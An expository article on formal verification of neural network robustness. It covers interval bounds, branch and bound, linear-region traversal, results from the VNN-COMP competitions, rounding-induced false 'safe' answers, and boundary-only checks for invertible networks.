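# Complete and boundary-only verification of neural network robustness

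## What a verifier must prove, and what "boundary" can mean

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in a given set. Testing checks only a finite sample of inputs, but the sets that matter are usually infinite, such as every image within a small distance of a photograph, or every speed and angle at which another aircraft might approach. A verifier is a program that attempts these proofs. A complete verifier determines whether the requirement holds on the whole set, though this often takes a great deal of computation. A boundary-only method examines only a border and infers the rest. Whether the inference is valid depends on which border the method examines, and the literature uses "boundary" for four different things.

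### The verification problem

A verification problem has three parts: a network N that turns one list of numbers into another, an input set X, and a safe set S of acceptable outputs. The verifier must show that N(x) lies in S for every x in X. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) sets out the problem in this form, which covers many cases. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) uses the same form for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The input set can include every intruder speed from 0 to 500 mph, and the safe set contains the acceptable steering advice.

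For image classifiers the usual requirement is local robustness: every input within a stated distance ε of an example x₀ must get the same class as x₀. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. Write s(x, c) for the score of class c on input x, and let c be the class of x₀. The margin against a rival class j is

margin(x, j) = s(x, c) − s(x, j).

If the scores are 2.1 for "cat", 1.4 for "dog" and 0.3 for "truck", and "cat" is correct, subtracting each rival's score from the score for "cat" gives margins of 0.7 and 1.8. The network is locally robust at x₀ when the smallest margin, over all rivals j and all inputs x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, is greater than zero. The set X of these inputs is a box when distance is measured as the largest change to any single coordinate. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses the common convenience of performing the subtraction in an extra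 layer at the end of the network, so the verifier only has to check whether the outputs stay positive.

A local robustness guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods that a verifier has checked. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that it does not extend to the neighbourhood of an unseen image. Verifiers that try to cover every possible input do not scale to networks as large as those local verifiers can handle.

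### ReLU networks and linear regions

Most networks in this literature use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive (the neuron is "on") or zero otherwise (the neuron is "off"). Once we fix which neurons are on and which are off, the whole network reduces to a single affine function (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant). The inputs that share an on/off pattern form a polyhedron, which researchers call a linear region.

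A network with two neurons is enough to see this:

g(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.5.

For positive x, only the left-hand neuron is on and g(x) = x − 0.5. For negative x, only the other neuron is on and g(x) = −x − 0.5. The two regions meet at x = 0.

Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019) proved in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* that the regions of larger networks fit together face to face, without overhanging edges. An algorithm can therefore step from one region to its neighbour through a shared face. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions of a region in use. One of their small networks has between three and seven regions, depending on the definition. The count is ambiguous even for g, because both neurons output zero at x = 0. That single point therefore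 has its own pattern, and some definitions count it as a third region. Under all six definitions, exact counting is intractable even for networks with one hidden layer, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false, so there is in general no efficient way to compute how many regions an exhaustive method would have to visit.

### Safe, unsafe and unknown

A verifier returns "safe" if it has a proof, "unsafe" if it has a counterexample (an input in X whose output falls outside S), and "unknown" otherwise. It is sound if it never returns "safe" when the property is false, and complete if, given enough time, it always returns "safe" or "unsafe". Jordan and colleagues, however, reserve "complete" for algorithms that compute the exact distance from an example to the nearest change of class.

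VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, penalizes wrong answers but not inconclusive ones. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points, as many as fifteen correct answers earn.

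Two of the entrants each lack one of these properties. SuperSimple, a minimal tool, is incomplete by design. It searches for counterexamples, computes some quick bounds, and gives up if the bounds are inconclusive. On the main track it found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the 1,182 found by the winner, α,β-CROWN, but it produced only 544 proofs against the winner's 1,982. Incompleteness does not explain the whole gap, because the winner also covered more benchmarks (24 against 17). SobolBox is unsound, which is more dangerous. It samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and returns "safe" if the range it has seen looks acceptable. Since the true range may be wider, its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers recorded only two incorrect or unsupported results from it, against 204 "safe" answers. This is weak evidence that SobolBox is reliable,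 because a false "safe" is discovered only when another tool produces a valid counterexample.

A complete verifier is guaranteed to settle a query only if given enough time, and a timeout leaves the user without an answer, much as an "unknown" result does. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) notes that exact verification of local robustness is NP-hard, so the worst cases probably require time exponential in the size of the problem. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark derived from 60,000 robustness queries on six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of these queries, and on 14.33% of those for the hardest network.

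Many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact real arithmetic, but the deployed program rounds, so a proof of a very small positive margin may not hold for the program that runs. The competition's organisers now check counterexamples in one fixed software environment, and they put those that fail an output condition by no more than 0.0001 in a separate category.

### Over-approximation: cheap proofs that often fail

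Finding the exact set of outputs takes a lot of computation, so most verifiers compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains all true outputs and possibly others. If this set lies inside S, the true outputs do too, and the verifier can correctly report "safe". If part of it lies outside S, the result is inconclusive, because that part may contain no true outputs.

The simplest version is interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper bound for every quantity through the network. Take

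f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − x on the input set [−1, 1],

and try to prove f(x) > 0. The term x + 1 lies in [0, 2], and the ReLU leaves that interval unchanged. The term −x lies in [−1, 1]. Adding the two intervals gives [−1, 3]. The lower bound is negative, so the verdict is "unknown". Yet x + 1 is never negative on this input set, so f(x) = x + 1 − x = 1 everywhere. The property holds with plenty of room and interval arithmetic cannot prove it.

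The reason is that the bound −1 requires x = −1 in one term and x = 1 in the other. Interval arithmetic lets the two occurrences of x vary independently, which is known as the dependency problem. Wang and colleagues give a slightly larger example, with a distance x in [4, 6], an angle y in [1, 5], two hidden neurons computing 2x + 3y and x + y, and an output equal to their difference. Plain intervals give [0, 22], which fails to prove that the output, a steering angle, stays below 20. Keeping the formulas symbolic gives x + 2y, and hence [6, 16], which proves it. The symbolic method also gives exactly 1 for f. It works less well when a ReLU's input can take either sign, because no single linear formula then describes the ReLU's output, and their system uses numeric bounds instead.

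A second source of slack is the wrapping effect, which *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) defines as the accuracy lost when a box encloses a set that is not a box. Liang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis*, observe that the slack grows with the size of the input set, which is one reason to give the verifier only part of that set.

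Better engineering alone will not remove the problem, because Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that for any network classifying three points there is a true robustness property that interval analysis cannot prove. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) extends the result to much tighter approximations and shows that cutting the input set into pieces can avoid this limit. For f, a piece of width w yields the interval [1 − w, 1 + w], so four pieces of width 0.5 complete the proof. Most complete verifiers work by splitting until every piece has a proof, and the number of pieces makes them slow.

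### Why checking only the edge is unsound

A verifier could save work by checking only the edge of the input set instead of all the pieces that fill it. This is sufficient if the set lies within one linear region, because an affine function on a box takes its smallest value at a corner. If the set spans even two regions, the smallest value can lie in the interior, where checking the edge would miss it.

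Suppose g from above is the margin of some classifier on the input set [−1, 1]. The edge consists of two points, and the margin is +0.5 at both. A verifier that checked only those points would return "safe". But the margin is negative for every x strictly between −0.5 and 0.5, so the classifier is wrong on half of the input set.

Computing the edge values more carefully would not help, because both are already exact. The check fails because g folds the interval at zero, so both halves produce the same outputs. The outputs fill [−0.5, 0.5], but both ends of the interval map to 0.5, and −0.5 comes from the middle. Liang and colleagues show a similar failure in a network with two inputs, two outputs and seven hidden neurons. When the input set is the square [−1, 1]², part of the edge of the output set comes from the interior of the square, not its edge. Edge checking is valid for networks that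 do not fold the input set in this way, but that property needs its own proof for each network.

The damage is one-sided. A counterexample found on the edge is a genuine counterexample, so "unsafe" remains trustworthy. Only "safe" loses its justification.

### Four things called a boundary

The edge in the last example is the input-set boundary, which is defined by the verification question and doesn't depend on the network. It consists of the four sides for the square [0, 1]², and 2d faces for a box with d input dimensions. A verifier can write it down before analyzing the network.

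The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin equals zero and the predicted class changes. For g it consists of the points −0.5 and 0.5, both well inside the input set. An input's distance to the boundary directly measures robustness. The input 0.8 is 0.3 away from the nearest change of class, so the classifier is robust there for any radius below 0.3. The verifier is not given this boundary in advance. Within one linear region the boundary is flat, a linear constraint of the form "score i equals score j", and *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020) bases its search on this fact. Across a whole network the boundary bends at every region it crosses. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) notes that the boundary between safe and unsafe is specified as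 a condition on outputs, and that the corresponding boundary in the input space often cannot be computed.

Control engineers use "boundary" for the edge of a controller's safe set, which here contains states of a moving system, such as positions and speeds, rather than outputs of a network. Suppose a point on a line moves with velocity −x, always back towards zero. It starts somewhere in [−0.5, 0.5], and positions with |x| ≥ 2 are unsafe. The function B(x) = 1 − x², called a barrier certificate, is non-negative exactly on [−1, 1], a region that contains the starting positions and excludes the unsafe ones. The velocity is −1 at x = 1 and +1 at x = −1, so the point moves inward at both edges. Because it moves continuously, it cannot leave the region without crossing an edge, so checking these two positions is enough to prove that it stays inside for all future time. Verifiers do not always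 limit their checks to the boundary. According to Ladner and colleagues, the cersyve benchmark in VNN-COMP requires proof that a learned certificate keeps the system inside at every state of a bounded space, for control tasks with two to six state variables.

The verdict boundary lies in the record of a computation, not in a set of inputs or states. Branch and bound splits a verification problem into subproblems until a quickly computed bound settles each one. These splits form a tree with the original problem at the root. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, define the verdict boundary as the list of depths, one for each path down the tree, at which subproblems turn from unproved to proved. In their example, ⟨3, 3, 2, 3, 3, 2⟩, the bound succeeds after three splits on four of the six paths and after two splits on the other two.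 The five subproblems above the boundary take computing time, but bounding them proves nothing by itself.

### What to ask of a method that skips work

Each of these boundaries supports a different shortcut, and four questions help to compare them: what the method skips, what justifies the skip, which verdicts it can return, and how the computation it needs grows with the number of input dimensions. The naive edge check skips the interior of the input set. No property of the network justifies this, so the check cannot soundly return "safe".

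How much computation a verifier needs is especially important because verification problems differ so much in size. In the benchmarks Ladner and colleagues list, ACAS Xu has 5 input dimensions, a small colour image has 3,072, and one aerospace vision task has 1.2 million. Halving a box once along every dimension produces 32 pieces for ACAS Xu and 2³⁰⁷², a number with 925 digits, for the small image. Each face of the image's box still has 3,071 dimensions, only one fewer than the box itself.

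## Exhaustive verification by splitting and by visiting every linear region

A complete verifier must account for the interior of the input set as well as its boundary. For a ReLU network, it can split the problem until a quickly computed bound is enough to decide each piece, or it can visit the linear regions one by one. Both procedures terminate, but the number of steps can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

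### Why exact verification is NP-complete

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample in a given input set is NP-complete when linear inequalities describe both the input set and the safe set. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. NP-complete questions are the hardest in the class, and a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for all of them.

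Proving membership in NP is the easy half. Suppose we are given the on/off pattern of the neurons at a claimed counterexample. With that pattern fixed, the network is affine, so solving a linear program (minimising an affine function subject to linear inequalities) shows in polynomial time whether any input with that pattern breaks the requirement.

The other half is a translation from 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause at once. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that encodes such formulas as ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. In a network of the same dimensions, each variable can become an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true).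 For the clause above, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if no clause fails. The second output is the sum of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables x. Each term is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so the sum is zero only when every input is exactly true or false. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A verifier that could always find such an input or rule it out quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe no algorithm can do.

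The result concerns the worst case as problems grow, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. The benchmark has 100 random formulas with 2 to 100 variables, half of them satisfiable. Three verifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA, got all 100 right. A fourth, PyRAT, found a solution to each of the 50 satisfiable formulas but proved only 9 of the other 50 unsatisfiable. This fits the theory, because a solution is itself a short proof that a formula is satisfiable, but nobody knows a general way to give short proofs that no solution exists. A verifier has to prove that no solution exists whenever it returns "safe".

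### From Reluplex and mixed-integer programming to branch and bound

The early complete verifiers used general-purpose solvers. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) describes two lines of work. One treats verification as satisfiability modulo theories, which combines true-or-false logic with arithmetic. Its best-known verifier is Reluplex (Guy Katz and colleagues, 2017), which extends the simplex algorithm for linear programs. Reluplex lets a neuron's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input, repairs the inconsistency, and splits the neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case only when repairs keep failing.

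The second and more popular line is mixed-integer programming, in which some variables may take only whole-number values. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, and call its output y. The encoding adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and requires

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, these inequalities force y = z, so the neuron is on. If a = 0, they force y = 0 and z ≤ 0, so it is off. Everything is linear except the requirement that a be 0 or 1. The solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program that over-approximates the network. If the bound is too weak, the solver tries a = 0 and a = 1 separately.

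This method is already branch and bound. In 2018 Rudy Bunel and colleagues brought the earlier methods into one branch-and-bound framework. Today's leading tools keep that framework but replace the general-purpose solver with bounds that are designed for neural networks and take much less computation.

### Branch and bound, step by step

Ren and colleagues set out the basic algorithm with a queue of unsolved subproblems, which at the start holds only the original problem.

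1. Take a subproblem from the queue and compute a lower bound on the margin, using any sound over-approximation.
2. If the bound is positive, the subproblem is proved and needs no more work.
3. If not, split the subproblem in two and put both halves in the queue.
4. Repeat. When the queue is empty, return "safe".

The split can divide an interval of inputs, or it can divide one neuron's behaviour into its on and off phases. In both cases the two halves together cover the parent, so proving the property for both halves proves it for the parent. Practical tools also run the network on likely counterexamples during the search, since finding a real one ends it.

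The earlier example f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − x on [−1, 1] illustrates input splitting. Interval arithmetic on the whole set gives a lower bound of −1, which is too low to prove the requirement f > 0. The set is then split at zero. On [−1, 0], the ReLU term lies in [0, 1] and −x lies in [0, 1], so the lower bound is 0. On [0, 1], the ReLU term lies in [1, 2] and −x lies in [−1, 0], so the lower bound is again 0. Neither half is proved, because the inequality is strict. Splitting both halves gives four pieces of width 0.5, each with a lower bound of 0.5, and the queue empties. The run computed seven bounds. The last four make up the proof, and the first three only showed that more splitting was needed.

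The number of pieces needed depends heavily on how close the property is to failing. On a piece of width w, the interval bound for f is 1 − w, while the true value is 1. The verifier needs 256 pieces to prove f > 0.99 by repeated halving. No number of pieces is enough to prove f ≥ 1, which is also true, because 1 − w is below 1 for every positive width. Splitting inputs with interval bounds is therefore complete only when the property holds with a positive margin.

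### Why splitting every ReLU settles the question

Splitting on ReLU phases removes that exception. A network with K neurons allows at most K such splits along any path of the tree. After the last one, every neuron has a fixed phase, so the network is affine on the remaining polyhedron and a linear program finds the exact minimum of the margin there. If the minimum is positive, the subproblem is proved. Otherwise, the input that attains it is a genuine counterexample. Because every path is finite, the algorithm always ends with "safe" or "unsafe".

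The argument requires the bound to be exact at the leaves of the tree, because Ren and colleagues' algorithm returns "unsafe" when all K phases are fixed and the bound is still negative. The function f has one neuron, which is on across the whole input set, so a single split fixes every phase. With plain interval arithmetic, the bound would still be −1 because of the dependency problem, and the algorithm would return "unsafe" for a property that holds, an error that symbolic bounds avoid.

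A complete verifier may have to solve up to 2ᴷ final subproblems. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. Real trees are far smaller, partly because a good bound settles most subproblems long before every phase is fixed, and some verifiers also skip nodes within the tree. Ren and colleagues list tree sizes between 163 and 2,535 nodes for five image classifiers. Many neurons, called stable neurons, never need a split because their input keeps the same sign over the whole input set.

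The number of unstable neurons therefore predicts difficulty better than the total number of neurons. ReluSplitter, a tool that Kaulen and colleagues include among the competition's benchmarks, demonstrates this by rewriting a network to compute the same function with fewer stable neurons. For example, since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), a plain x can be replaced with two neurons that both switch on and off as x varies within [−1, 1]. On this benchmark, α,β-CROWN settled 77.7% of the instances, PyRAT 35.0%, and nnenum, a tool that tracks sets of values through the network, 10.9%.

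### What α,β-CROWN adds

α,β-CROWN won the 2025 competition. Its name comes from two sets of numbers that it tunes in order to tighten its bounds. For an unstable neuron with input z between l and u, it traps the output between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

Passing such lines backwards through the layers gives an affine lower bound on the margin, and the minimum of this bound over a box is easy to compute. The slopes affect how tight the bound is. For the earlier function g(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.5 on [−1, 1], lower slopes of 1 and 0 for the two neurons give the line x − 0.5, with a minimum of −1.5. Equal slopes cancel, leaving −0.5, which is the true minimum. α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. The β values are multipliers that include the constraints from earlier ReLU splits in the same calculation, so the tool need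 not solve a linear program at every node.

Every permitted choice of α and β gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early makes the bound looser but never unsound. Graphics processors can run the calculation on many subproblems at once. α,β-CROWN adds cutting planes (extra inequalities that trim the over-approximation) and still uses a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best-performing tools seem to be converging on this combination of fast linear bounds and branch and bound.

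### Visiting every linear region

Branch and bound starts with the whole problem and splits it, while the polytope-traversal algorithm of Xu and colleagues starts from a single point and works outwards. It computes the on/off pattern at that point, which identifies the surrounding linear region, and then looks for neighbouring regions.

In a network with one hidden layer of M neurons, each neuron is on on one side of a hyperplane and off on the other. A region is the intersection of M half-spaces, and its pattern is a string of M bits recording which neurons are on. Crossing a face of the region flips one bit. The algorithm flips each bit in turn and uses a linear program to check whether any input has the new pattern. If so, the new region joins a queue unless the algorithm has already found it; otherwise, that hyperplane does not form a face of the region. The search ends when the queue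 is empty. The network is affine within each region, so a linear program can determine exactly whether the property holds there.

In a deeper network, the input to a second-layer neuron is affine within each first-layer region but bends wherever a first-layer neuron switches, so the neuron does not have a single hyperplane. The algorithm therefore visits the first-layer regions one by one and runs the same search over the second layer's hyperplanes within each, and so on down to the last layer.

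Xu and colleagues prove that, for any ReLU network and any closed convex input set, this search reaches every non-empty region that overlaps the set. They show that it cannot get stuck. Take two non-empty regions whose patterns differ in several bits, and suppose that flipping any one of those bits in the first pattern gave an empty set. Then the corresponding inequalities would all be redundant, and one could delete them together without enlarging the first region. But without them the description also covers the second region, which is a contradiction. So at least one flip leads to a non-empty neighbour that is one bit closer to the second region, and repeating the step reaches it.

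The number of regions depends on the number of inputs as well as the number of neurons. A network that Xu and colleagues trained with two inputs and 20 hidden neurons had 91 regions in the square [−1, 1]². Twenty neurons have more than a million conceivable on/off patterns, but 20 lines can cut a plane into at most 211 parts. But with 784 inputs, the number of pixels in a small image of a digit, a first layer of 40 neurons can produce all 2⁴⁰ patterns, about a trillion.

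Restricting the search to a small input set makes the algorithm usable. Before starting, it discards every hyperplane that does not cut through the set, which reduces the worst case from 2ᴹ patterns to 2ᵀ, where T is the number of hyperplanes that remain. Branch and bound gets the same saving from stable neurons. Memory remains a problem because the algorithm stores every pattern it has checked.

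The paper's experiments are small. One covers three properties across all 45 ACAS Xu networks. For two of the properties, the networks that failed did so in the first region visited. For the third, most failures turned up within 10,000 regions. Another experiment tests a digit classifier with 60 hidden neurons on 50 images. When each pixel could change by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the classifier was not robust on 11 of the images. At 0.05, some counterexamples lay in the same region as the original image, while others were found only after the search had visited more than 10,000 regions. Xu and colleagues argue that traversal has advantages over mixed-integer programming, but these case studies time only the traversal, so they are not evidence that it is faster.

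The opposite may be true on large problems, because one good bound in branch and bound can eliminate a subproblem that contains thousands of linear regions, whereas full traversal must enter each of them. However, traversal gives the exact affine formula in every region, which helps answer other questions, such as whether the output always increases with a given input. Methods for neural barrier certificates also use traversal but visit only the regions that a zero surface crosses.

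### What complete verifiers can settle

Progress since Reluplex is easiest to see on ACAS Xu. The original verification times for the benchmark's 186 standard instances ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2025 competition, three tools (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum) each solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per instance.

Across the 16 benchmarks of the 2025 regular track, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of 2,699 instances, or 95%. That figure overstates the state of the art because 1,080 of the instances come from safeNLP, a sentence-classification benchmark with tiny networks. The table shows how much the results vary between benchmarks.

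| Benchmark (2025) | Parameters | Input dimensions | Limit per instance | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 129 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 125 of 200 |

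The image benchmarks leave out instances that a quick bound can prove, so the shares in the last three rows would be higher on randomly chosen images. Parameter count also predicts difficulty poorly. The vision transformers are the hardest entry in the table, although they are about fifty times smaller than the CIFAR-100 networks. The transformers contain softmax, a smooth operation that no finite number of on/off splits makes affine, so the completeness argument for ReLU networks does not cover them. Yet α,β-CROWN settled all 18 instances for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of those instances allow only one pixel to change, which leaves few neurons unstable.

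No verifier is best on everything. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a chapter published by Leiden University, found that the top verifiers complement one another more than any one dominates. In the 2022 competition, for example, nnenum solved many instances that PeregriNN did not, and vice versa. A user with one important query may do better running several tools than giving one tool more time.

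### What a timeout does to completeness

Even the best complete verifier fails to resolve some queries, and a timeout gives the user no more information than an "unknown". On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN had not resolved 71 of 200 instances after 100 seconds. PyRAT is complete for ReLU networks according to its developers, but it left 41 of the 50 unsatisfiable formulas in the 3-SAT benchmark unproved.

A longer time limit helps, but nobody can say in advance how long is enough. Each further level of splitting can double the number of subproblems, so doubling the time limit may allow only one more level.

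Leaving out timeouts also distorts the robustness rate, because the queries that finish tend to be the easy ones. Counting every timeout as "not proved" is safer and makes the rate a lower bound on the share of images for which the classifier is robust. If a branch and bound run is interrupted, its finished subproblems stay proved, and the smallest bound over all the current pieces is a valid lower bound on the margin for the whole input set.

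### Rounding errors and false "safe" answers

The example f shows how rounding can make a proven property fail in a program. In exact arithmetic, f equals 1 everywhere on [−1, 1], so f(x) ≥ 1 is true. But at x = 4 × 10⁻⁸, a program that uses 32-bit numbers rounds x + 1 to 1, subtracts x, and rounds the result to about 0.99999994. The program therefore violates f ≥ 1, even though the proof is correct in exact arithmetic. It still satisfies f > 0, because the rounding error is tiny compared with the margin of 1.

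The verifier also rounds, so it may report a lower bound slightly above the true one. A tool can avoid this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers say it stays sound under floating-point arithmetic. α,β-CROWN runs in 32-bit or 64-bit precision.

In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that rounding could make the same input violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They scored the results twice, once requiring counterexamples to strictly violate the property on the organisers' machine and once allowing a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. On CIFAR-100, the tool NNV returned "safe" for 190 of the 200 instances and found no counterexamples. It came first under the strict rule, well ahead of α,β-CROWN. Under the tolerant rule, 19 of its "safe" answers counted as wrong, and its score fell from 1,900 points to −1,140. NNV includes a statistical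 mode that offers only probabilistic guarantees, which might account for some of these answers.

The tolerant rule also raised the count of wrong or unsupported results for SobolBox, the sampling tool, from 55 to 437.

A sound verifier can be penalized under the tolerant rule. If a property holds by a margin of less than 10⁻⁶, a verifier can correctly prove it and still be penalized because the rule accepts a "counterexample" that does not quite violate it. PyRAT's two penalties, on a benchmark about small camera movements, may have arisen this way.

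SoundnessBench gives stronger evidence of bugs. Its networks were trained with planted counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find, so the correct answer for all 50 instances is "unsafe". NeuralSAT found 30 of the counterexamples but returned "safe" on 12 other instances. CORA found none and returned "safe" on 18. All 30 false answers incurred penalties under the tolerant rule but not under the strict one. Both tools use methods that are sound in theory, so the errors probably come from the code or its arithmetic.

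α,β-CROWN found all 50 and had no recorded errors anywhere in the regular track under either rule. Its own team proposed SoundnessBench, though, and it also found more counterexamples than any other entrant, which left its rivals with few chances to catch it in a mistake. An "unsafe" answer comes with an input that anyone can run through the network, but a "safe" answer usually comes with nothing to check. Kaulen and colleagues name a longer-term goal of requiring tools to produce proofs of their "safe" answers, which would allow a separate and much simpler program to check them.

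## Invertible networks: checking only the edge of the input set

Checking only the edge of the input set gave a false "safe" result for the earlier function g because g folds its interval. In 2022 Liang and colleagues built a verification method for networks that never fold their inputs because they are homeomorphisms, meaning continuous one-to-one maps with continuous inverses. *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2023) extended the method. A homeomorphism maps the edge of the input set exactly onto the edge of the output set, so checking the edge can replace checking the whole set. This works only if the safe set has no holes, a condition that both papers state too weakly.

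### From differential equations to neural networks

The method comes from control theory. A differential equation dx/dt = f(x) gives the velocity of a system in each state, and an engineer wants to show that every path from a set of starting states reaches a target and avoids unsafe states. In *Reach-Avoid Verification for Nonlinear Systems Based on Boundary Analysis*, Bai Xue, Arvind Easwaran and colleagues tracked only the edge of the starting set. According to *Reach-avoid Verification Based on Convex Optimization* (2022), this works when f is locally Lipschitz, meaning that the velocities of nearby states differ at most in proportion to the distance between them. *Over- and Under-Approximating Reachable Sets for Perturbed Delay Differential Equations* (2018) extends the method to a class of systems whose velocity also depends on past states.

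The Lipschitz condition gives every starting state exactly one path. Two different paths can therefore never meet, because the meeting point would have two paths leading back in time. In the earlier example with velocity −x, a point that starts at x₀ is at x₀/e after one unit of time. The interval [−0.5, 0.5] shrinks to about [−0.18, 0.18], and its endpoints move to the endpoints of the smaller interval.

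A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a network built on the same principle. A small network supplies the velocity f, the input is the starting state, and the output is the state at a fixed later time. *Augmented Neural ODEs* (Emilien Dupont, Arnaud Doucet and Yee Whye Teh, 2019) includes a proof that this map is a homeomorphism. The map is continuous because nearby starting states stay close over a fixed time, and it is one-to-one because paths from different starting states never meet. Solving the equation backwards in time gives a continuous inverse. Because the map is a homeomorphism, there are functions a neural ODE cannot learn to compute, such as g.

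Invertible residual networks have the property because of how their layers are built. Each layer computes x + r(x), where r always brings two points closer together. If two different inputs x and x′ had the same output, r(x) and r(x′) would be exactly as far apart as x and x′, which contradicts the condition on r.

A homeomorphism must have as many outputs as inputs, so a classifier that maps 784 pixels to 10 scores cannot be one as a whole. Networks that are not homeomorphisms need a weaker property or a check of part of the input set's interior.

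### The algorithm

Liang and colleagues' algorithm for invertible networks has three steps.

1. List the faces of the input set.
2. Compute an over-approximation of the outputs from each face, using any sound method. Split the faces into smaller pieces if the result is too loose.
3. If every over-approximation lies inside the safe set, return "safe". Otherwise, return "unknown".

This can work because a homeomorphism maps interior points to interior points and edge points to edge points. Any input in the interior of the input set has a small open ball around it that also lies in the set. By Brouwer's invariance of domain theorem, a continuous one-to-one map between spaces of equal dimension sends that ball to an open set. This open set contains the output and lies within the output set, so the output is an interior point. The same argument applied to the inverse shows that edge points go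 to edge points.

Liang and colleagues demonstrate the saving on a network with two inputs, five hidden neurons and two outputs. The input set is [0, 1]², and the outputs must stay in the box [−3.85, −1.85] × [−0.9, 1.7]. Interval arithmetic cannot prove this from the whole square or from its four unsplit sides, although the sides give a smaller over-approximation. The proof needs 10,000 smaller squares if the method checks the whole set, but 400 segments, 100 on each side, if it checks only the edge.

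Bounds also tend to be tighter on each piece of the edge. On the side x = 1, for example, x is constant, so the dependency problem disappears for that coordinate but remains for the others.

### A hole in the theorem, and a repair

Both papers require the safe set to be simply connected, meaning that it is in one piece and any closed loop inside it can shrink to a point without leaving it. The soundness proof cites a lemma from the earlier work on differential equations. *Under-approximating backward reachable sets by polytopes*, by Xue, She and Easwaran, also assumes that its target region is simply connected.

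In two dimensions, the condition is sufficient for an input box. The edge of the box is a single loop, and the network maps it to a loop in the safe set. If that second loop surrounded an unsafe output, it could not shrink to a point without crossing that output.

The condition is too weak in three or more dimensions. The counterexample and repair that follow were derived for this reference and appear in neither paper. In the counterexample, the network is the identity map, which a neural ODE with zero velocity computes. The input set is the unit ball in three dimensions, and the safe set is the shell of points between 0.5 and 1.5 from the centre. The shell is simply connected, because any loop in it can slide around the hollow and shrink to a point. The edge of the input set, the unit sphere, lies entirely inside the shell, so an exact edge check returns "safe". But every input less than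 0.5 from the centre maps to itself and is therefore unsafe.

The same failure occurs with a box and plain interval arithmetic. Points on the faces of the cube [−1, 1]³ lie at distances between 1 and about 1.73 from the centre. If the safe shell has inner radius 0.5 and outer radius 2, and the faces are split finely enough, the published algorithm returns "safe", although the centre is again a counterexample.

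Requiring the safe set S to be closed, and its complement, the set of unsafe outputs, to have no bounded connected component, fixes the problem. Under these conditions, if the input set X is closed and bounded, N is a homeomorphism on X, and N maps the edge of X into S, then N maps all of X into S.

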